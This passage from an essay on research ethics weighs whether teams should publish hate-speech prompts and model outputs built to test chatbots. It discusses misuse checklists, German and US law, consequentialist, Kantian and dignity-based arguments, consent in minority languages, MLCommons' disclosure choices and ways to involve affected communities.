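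**A research-only label** shows honest users how the team wants the data used. The label alone changes neither the number of misusers reached nor their chance of success in the formula for added risk. It means more when it is part of a licence and the team controls who gets the data. The team could then report how many requests it received, how many it refused and what it would do about a breach. Zheng and colleagues mention no licence or access condition in their ethics statement.

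A claim to have followed a policy is useful only if readers know which policy and what it required. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found a few papers that mention following ethical guidelines without naming them. Approval from a university ethics board can also mean less than it appears to, because these boards mainly review research on human subjects and may decide that prompts written by a model are outside their remit.

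In a well-known computer security case, researchers tested whether they could introduce vulnerabilities into Linux, a widely used operating system, by submitting flawed changes to its developers without their consent. When the researchers consulted their university's ethics board during peer review, it ruled that the work was not human subjects research. A leading conference accepted the paper, but it was withdrawn after a public controversy. A board's decision that it has nothing to review is therefore no evidence that a project is harmless. Authors should describe what they submitted to the board, what it considered and what they changed as a result.

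### Kaffee and colleagues' checklist and its critics

Kaffee and colleagues propose eight questions for authors, which they would like conferences to add to existing checklists. The wording here is shortened.

| Question | Subject |
|---|---|
| C1 | Did you state the intended use of what you created? |
| C2 | Could companies or governments use it for surveillance? |
| C3 | Could it have a military application? |
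| C4 | Could people use it to harm or oppress any group, particularly a marginalised one? |
| C5 | Could people use it to manipulate others, for instance through disinformation? |
| C6 | Did you use your institution's or other resources to limit misuse? |
| C7 | Did your institution give you ethics training that covered misuse? |
| C8 | Did your institution's ethics board review and approve the work for dual use? |

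Lent and colleagues object that security researchers will typically answer "yes" to C3, C4 and C5. This objection is especially relevant to C4 when the data falls in a hate category. A team with 100 one-sentence seed prompts and a team with 20,000 racist outputs would both answer "yes", although the second release could do far more harm. If the answer is the same for every paper in a field, reviewers can't use the question to decide which papers need attention.

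The objection does not apply to C6 to C8, where answers will differ between teams. But C7 and C8 partly measure an institution's resources. An independent researcher may have no ethics board, and van Miltenburg's respondents raised the same concern about people in industry. Even C4 may help a team that has never thought about misuse. Kaffee and colleagues present the checklist as a starting point for discussion, not a pass-or-fail test.

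A better version would ask for an explanation after each "yes". Happe and Cito suggest asking authors what concrete steps prevent harm and what remaining harm they accept. The team with 20,000 outputs might answer that it has withheld all of them, that approved reviewers can see a sample, and that it accepts a small risk of a leak. A reviewer could compare that answer with the release. These questions cover only misuse, so a checklist such as HarmCheck would still be needed for exposure.

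### Legal limits and research exemptions

An ethics board or conference can't authorise a release that is against the law. Section 130 of Germany's Criminal Code makes it an offence to distribute or make publicly accessible material that incites hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group. The penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison. Publicly denying the Holocaust in a way likely to disturb the public peace is also an offence. An exemption adopted from section 86 applies to the distribution offence when the material serves purposes such as art, science, research, teaching or reporting on current or historical events.

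The exemption depends on the purpose of the distribution, so it does not automatically cover every upload by a researcher. Sending hateful outputs to approved reviewers who are checking an automated judge has a clear research purpose. That purpose is harder to show for a file that anyone can download, including people who want to repost it. A research-only licence may help to show the team's intent, but it would not be conclusive. Seed prompts probably carry less legal risk than outputs, because a request for a hateful post does not necessarily incite hatred, though a prompt that includes abuse could.

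Legal protection for researchers varies between countries and can be weaker than it looks. Lent and colleagues explain that in the United States, good-faith security research is protected by Department of Justice guidelines for federal prosecutors, updated in 2022, rather than by a statute. Some research may therefore be unlawful even though prosecutors will not pursue it. The guidelines cover security testing, not hate speech, much of which is lawful in the United States. A team with members in two countries should get legal advice before it uploads any outputs, since publishing a file may be lawful in one country and a crime in the other.

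## Consent, fairness and who should decide

Publishing a hate dataset can be unfair even when it is legal and reviewers have approved it. Members of targeted groups bear most of the harm from exposure and misuse, usually without having agreed to it. The benefits go to everyone who uses a safer chatbot, and to chatbot companies, whose products are tested for free.

Members of targeted groups also use chatbots, so they share in the benefit. But they gain more from a test with separate results for each group than from one with a single score for hate speech.

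### A case for release based on consequences

One argument for release weighs everyone's gains against everyone's losses:

1. A team should choose the option that does most for people's wellbeing overall.
2. Publishing hate prompts helps developers find and repair failures, which benefits many people.
3. The harm from publishing is smaller than this benefit.
4. Therefore, the team should publish.

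In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) analyse an invented case with a similar structure. A company uses AI to match applicants with jobs, and the public suspects the system of racial and gender bias. Thieves steal the applications and the model and post them online. Many applicants ask everyone to delete the data, and the public copies disappear, but a research group still has a copy. Studying it could expose the bias and help far more future applicants than the theft harmed. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would therefore approve of the study.

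For a hate dataset, the third premise is uncertain because nobody has measured the harm. But the argument has a deeper problem, which would remain even if the figures were known. Adding up gains and losses can favour a plan that costs a few people a great deal for a tiny gain to everyone else. Suppose a team can either publish everything or withhold the model outputs:

| Invented figures | Publish everything | Withhold the outputs |
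|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each of 1,000,000 users | 1 unit | 0.9 units |
| Harm to each of 1,000 members of a minority | 100 units | 10 units |
| Total benefit | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| Total harm | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Benefit minus harm | 900,000 | 890,000 |

Publishing everything has the better total, but each user gains only a tenth of a unit from the outputs, while each of the 1,000 people suffers 90 more units of harm.

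A consequentialist can reply that harm to people who are already badly off should count for more. If it counts double, publishing everything scores 800,000 and withholding the outputs scores 880,000, so the ranking reverses. This is a reasonable change, but someone has to choose the weight, and we can't determine it by experiment.

Kohno and colleagues mention a stricter standard from the philosopher John Rawls, who accepted unequal shares only if they also benefit the worst off. If the 1,000 people are the worst off, neither plan meets that standard, because both leave them with more harm than benefit. To meet it, a team would have to reduce the harm further or make the test much more useful to the groups it names.

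### Using people's degradation as material

Kohno and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the stolen applications when they apply Immanuel Kant's ethics, which forbids treating people merely as a means to someone else's end. On this view, the applicants still have a right to privacy after the theft, and even asking their permission would mean using their stolen contact details. The researchers should therefore not use the data, however many people the study might help.

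A similar argument applies to a hate dataset:

1. Nobody may use other people merely as a means.
2. A team that publishes a collection of abuse uses a group's degradation as material for improving a product, without its members' agreement.
3. Therefore, the team should not publish without that agreement.

One objection is that the applications belonged to particular people, who asked for their deletion. An invented prompt about Muslims contains no particular Muslim's data, and no team could get the consent of every Muslim. Applied strictly, the argument would also rule out tests such as HateCheck, which exist partly to protect the groups they name.

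A defender can reply that Kant forbids only treating people merely as a means. A team does not do this if it designs the test partly for their benefit, involves some of them in its decisions and publishes no more abuse than the test needs. Kohno and colleagues also describe contractualism, a modern view related to Kant's, which holds that people should act only in ways that nobody could reasonably reject. This standard fits a hate dataset better than individual consent does. A member of a targeted group could reasonably reject the publication of thousands of finished insults when a table of verdicts would do, but would have less reason to reject a few hundred one-sentence requests that reveal how a model treats that group.

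The original argument for consent still applies almost fully when a prompt quotes a private person's post or names a real victim. The team can ask that person for permission and should leave the text out if they refuse.

In *Dignity and Defamation*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues instead that hate speech is wrong because it undermines people's dignity, by which he means their standing as equal members of society. People whose standing is secure can leave home without expecting humiliation, discrimination or violence. Lasting public displays of hatred weaken that assurance and let bigots know that others share their views. Waldron considers published words particularly damaging because they endure.

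He distinguishes this harm from offence, although he accepts that the two are hard to separate in practice. If he is right, a content warning can't fully answer the objection to publishing hateful text, because it prepares readers for distress but doesn't stop the text from damaging a group's standing once someone copies it.

Waldron was defending laws against public hate speech, so his argument needs care when applied to research data. A team that stores a racist output is only mentioning it, and people who learn of the project may even be reassured that someone is working on the problem. But if someone posts the output on social media as abuse, it becomes the kind of display Waldron describes. His argument therefore supports withholding abusive outputs much more strongly than withholding seed prompts.

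Waldron argues that no government can protect everyone by force, in reply to the objection that people's security depends on the police and the courts, whatever strangers publish. American troops escorted Black pupils into a school in Little Rock in 1957, but the state can't escort everyone who might face discrimination, so the law depends on ordinary people's cooperation. By the same reasoning, researchers have some responsibility for the text they publish.

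The degree of responsibility is unclear. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a review of Waldron's later book, *The Harm in Hate Speech*, notes that he argues mainly from plausible moral intuitions and avoids a systematic theory. Someone who doubts that an isolated racist leaflet damages a group's standing will worry even less about a row in a data file.

### Scientific freedom and public accountability

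A third argument starts from the public's interest in checking what companies and researchers claim:

1. Researchers should be free to publish their work unless there is a strong reason against it.
2. Millions of people use commercial models, so outsiders should be able to check claims about their safety.
3. Outsiders can't check those claims without the evidence behind them.
4. Therefore, researchers should publish their data unless the likely harm is serious.

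Experience in computer security supports this. Lent and colleagues explain that the field has largely rejected secrecy as protection, because secrets are hard to keep and can make people feel safer than they are. But they acknowledge that the openness researchers need helps criminals too, and that innocent people can be hurt as a result.

The main weakness in the argument that datasets must be public so that others can check the findings is that approved reviewers can check them without a public file. Freedom to report a finding also differs from a right to distribute every text behind it, especially when distribution harms other people.

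Supporters of openness can answer that the team that holds the data chooses the reviewers and may choose friendly ones. This is less of a problem if the team appoints critics, including people from targeted groups, and lets them publish their conclusions.

Waldron discusses a related argument from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that banning hate speech could make other laws less legitimate. Waldron believes the loss of legitimacy would be very small with proper safeguards. Dworkin's argument concerns what a government may forbid, so it doesn't show that a team must publish its own dataset. It would matter more if a state banned datasets containing hate speech altogether.

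Kohno and colleagues do not choose between ethical theories. They simplified their cases to two options and removed most of the uncertainty, so the cases can't settle a real decision. The cases are more useful for understanding disagreements. For example, new evidence about refusal rates may satisfy a reviewer who is counting benefits but not one who is defending a right. Kohno and colleagues also warn researchers not to pick whichever theory supports a decision they have already made.

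### Who defines the harm

All three arguments depend on someone's judgement of how harmful the text is. According to Kirk and colleagues, several scholars of data and power, including Benjamin, D'Ignazio and Klein, hold that people who suffer a harm have priority in defining it. They argue that these people know the harm from experience, while the most privileged people are badly placed to recognise it, a problem D'Ignazio and Klein call the "privilege hazard".

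Members of a targeted group may recognise coded insults and local stereotypes that outsiders miss. It is less plausible that membership alone qualifies someone to judge what is harmful. Sap and colleagues found that annotators' racist beliefs predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts much better than their race did. Some members of a group may also never have encountered a particular kind of abuse, or may have encountered it without finding it harmful.

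A more defensible version gives people priority on the questions their experience helps to answer. A Roma adviser may know better than the researchers whether a joke relies on an old slander. A security researcher can test whether an attack prompt also works for questions about weapons, which the adviser can't judge from that experience. Neither can settle alone whether the benefits justify release, since that also depends on how much weight each person's interests deserve.

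If, as Waldron argues, hate speech damages people's standing, it can harm someone who never sees it or is not upset by it. One adviser's lack of distress therefore does not prove that a text is harmless.

### When members of a group disagree

No adviser can speak for a whole group. The musician who named his band after a slur wanted to take away its power, but other people the word insults may never want to see it in print. The leaders of a religious organisation may be good advisers on hatred of their religion but poor ones on hatred of its gay members.

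A vote can hide differences between groups of advisers. Suppose a team consults ten advisers, and seven support publishing all the prompts. The other three are the only disabled advisers, and all of them object to the prompts about disability. The team could read the 7–3 result as approval even though every adviser with direct experience of that abuse rejected that part of the file. The team should record the advisers' reasons, count objections separately for each group and consider withholding only the disputed prompts.

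Advocacy organisations are easier to find than individuals and may have years of experience dealing with hate. They also have political aims and donors. A team should consult more than one, as well as people who do not work for any. If those consulted still disagree, the team should publish a short account of the disagreement and take responsibility for the decision, without claiming that "the community" approved.

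### Whether withholding text is paternalistic

Paternalism means limiting people's choices for their own good. It is paternalistic to withhold hateful text because it might upset members of a minority who have not asked for that protection. Withholding attack prompts to prevent harassment restricts some people to protect others, so it is not paternalistic.

In another of Kohno and colleagues' cases, researchers find a security flaw in an implanted medical device whose maker has gone out of business. Nobody can repair the flaw, and by assumption nobody will ever exploit it. If patients learn of it, some will live in fear, and others will give up a device that would have added ten years to their lives. The consequentialist analysis favours silence, while the Kantian analysis favours telling patients, even if most would prefer not to know, because they have a right to make an informed choice.

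Members of a targeted group may have a right to know what a widely used model writes about them. The argument from rights therefore supports disclosure here, although it supported leaving the data alone in the case of the stolen applications. A team can't assume that respecting a targeted group always means withholding text.

Members of targeted groups may also want to study hateful text. In the Korean study by Kim and colleagues, many participants came to see themselves as protecting their community, even though the task distressed them. A rule that keeps hateful text from people for their own protection could exclude the researchers best able to notice a mislabelled insult, and people at well-known universities already find it easier to get access to restricted data. A better approach is to describe the material accurately, let qualified people decide for themselves whether to read it,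 and never refuse access because someone belongs to a targeted group.

### Consent in minority languages

Consent is harder still when a team writes hate prompts in a language with few speakers or little digital text. Lent and colleagues describe two research traditions with different rules on consent. Computer security researchers usually need permission to test someone else's online service, but not to test software on their own machines, even if the licence forbids it. Researchers who work on minority languages increasingly seek consent from the community whose language they use.

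A team that downloads an open model and tests it with hate prompts in a minority language could therefore satisfy the first tradition and violate the second. Lent and colleagues warn that using a language for security tests without consent could make it a "mere tool for experimentation" and alienate its speakers. Some of these communities are already trying to save their language or overcome its stigma. A public file of mostly insults might be one of the few datasets in that language.

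But waiting also carries a risk, because safeguards can be weaker in languages that developers have neglected, and attackers can exploit this gap while researchers are still looking for people to consult. Lent and colleagues point out that the gap can endanger other people as well as the language's speakers. Research has done little to close it. English appeared in 97% of the 80 papers they examined, and only one paper worked with a language they consider truly low-resource, Tibetan.

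They do not offer a procedure for resolving the conflict, but separating the test from the publication would remove much of it. The danger of delay is a reason to test soon and tell developers about serious failures, but a much weaker reason to put the prompts online. A team could start with a small private test, consult speakers while it runs, and publish the prompts only if the consultation supports it.

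The private test would still use the language without full consent. The test is easier to justify if the team keeps it small, tells speakers about it promptly and gives them the results. A fixed consultation period, such as two months, would prevent an indefinite search for agreement.

Who can consent on behalf of speakers depends on the language. A small community may have a language council or elders whom most speakers recognise. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and no such body, so a team can only seek advice from a range of people and should not present that advice as consent.

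### MLCommons' consultation on two hazards

MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark covers both child sexual exploitation and hate, and withholds results for individual models in both categories. Maple and colleagues report that child-safety experts in Europe and North America reviewed the approach to child sexual exploitation, the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. Because of these experts' advice, MLCommons expects to publish results for each model in future.

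Child-safety experts advised on what to publish, but Maple and colleagues describe no comparable consultation on hate when explaining their disclosure decisions. Some of the outside experts who saw the disclosure plan may have known the subject, but Maple and colleagues do not mention targeted groups or organisations that represent them. MLCommons had involved social workers and journalists in writing Hindi hate prompts for AILuminate, though their advice was about what to test, not what to publish.

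The difference has practical reasons. Child protection has recognised specialist organisations and a widely shared aim, while hate affects many groups that may want different things. This makes consultation on hate harder but also more useful, because a team can't guess what all these groups would prefer. Some might want to know which models insult them most often, while others might worry that such a ranking would direct abusers to the most compliant model.

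Consulting advisers could not have produced that ranking in the first version, because that version could not meet MLCommons' own condition on margins of error. But advisers could still have influenced the next version, for example by asking for enough prompts about each group to compare the groups. MLCommons could consult them during the review of the disclosure policy planned for that version.

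### Forms of participation that can change a dataset

Participation is worth the effort if it can change the result. Interviews with people who deal with online hate led the HateCheck team to add tests for posts that condemn hate. The Korean participants' experiences shaped the prompts they tried. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, a member organisation's proposal on margins of error changed what the consortium may publish.

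Kohno and colleagues go further and suggest that researchers might let affected groups lead the decision. In the case of the stolen applications, researchers would consult the people whose data was stolen and the people a biased system could harm. These groups might disagree, so there would still need to be a way to settle conflicts.

**Paid advisers** can join before the team writes any prompts, when changes are easy to make. Three advisers for each of ten groups, working ten hours each at $40 an hour, would cost $12,000. That may be too much for a student project, which could cover fewer groups or reuse an existing test. A company that benefits from the dataset could help pay the advisers, provided it has no say in choosing them. Their pay should not depend on whether they recommend release.

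**Community review before release** gives people outside the team a chance to object. The team could show reviewers a masked sample, the list of groups and the release plan, provide the full text on request, and allow four weeks for responses. It should state in advance which decisions the reviewers control. It could reasonably let them block individual prompts about their own group, but not unfavourable findings, because an organisation might want to suppress a result that embarrasses it. The review is a formality if the team has already announced a release date and won't move it.

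**A route for removal requests** lets the team fix problems that nobody noticed before release. Young and Moody promise to remove prompts only for the people who wrote them. A team that publishes a hate speech dataset also needs to accept requests from people whom the text names or attacks. These people should not have to prove their religion, ethnicity or sexuality to a stranger, since the team can judge most requests from the text and the reason given.

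The team could hide a disputed row while it decides, then publish a new version with a note of how many rows it removed and why. It should remove private people's details almost automatically. Other removal requests need more thought, because someone hostile to a group could ask the team to delete every prompt about it so that the dataset no longer tests for hate speech against that group. The team can move offensive but useful prompts to the restricted part of the dataset.
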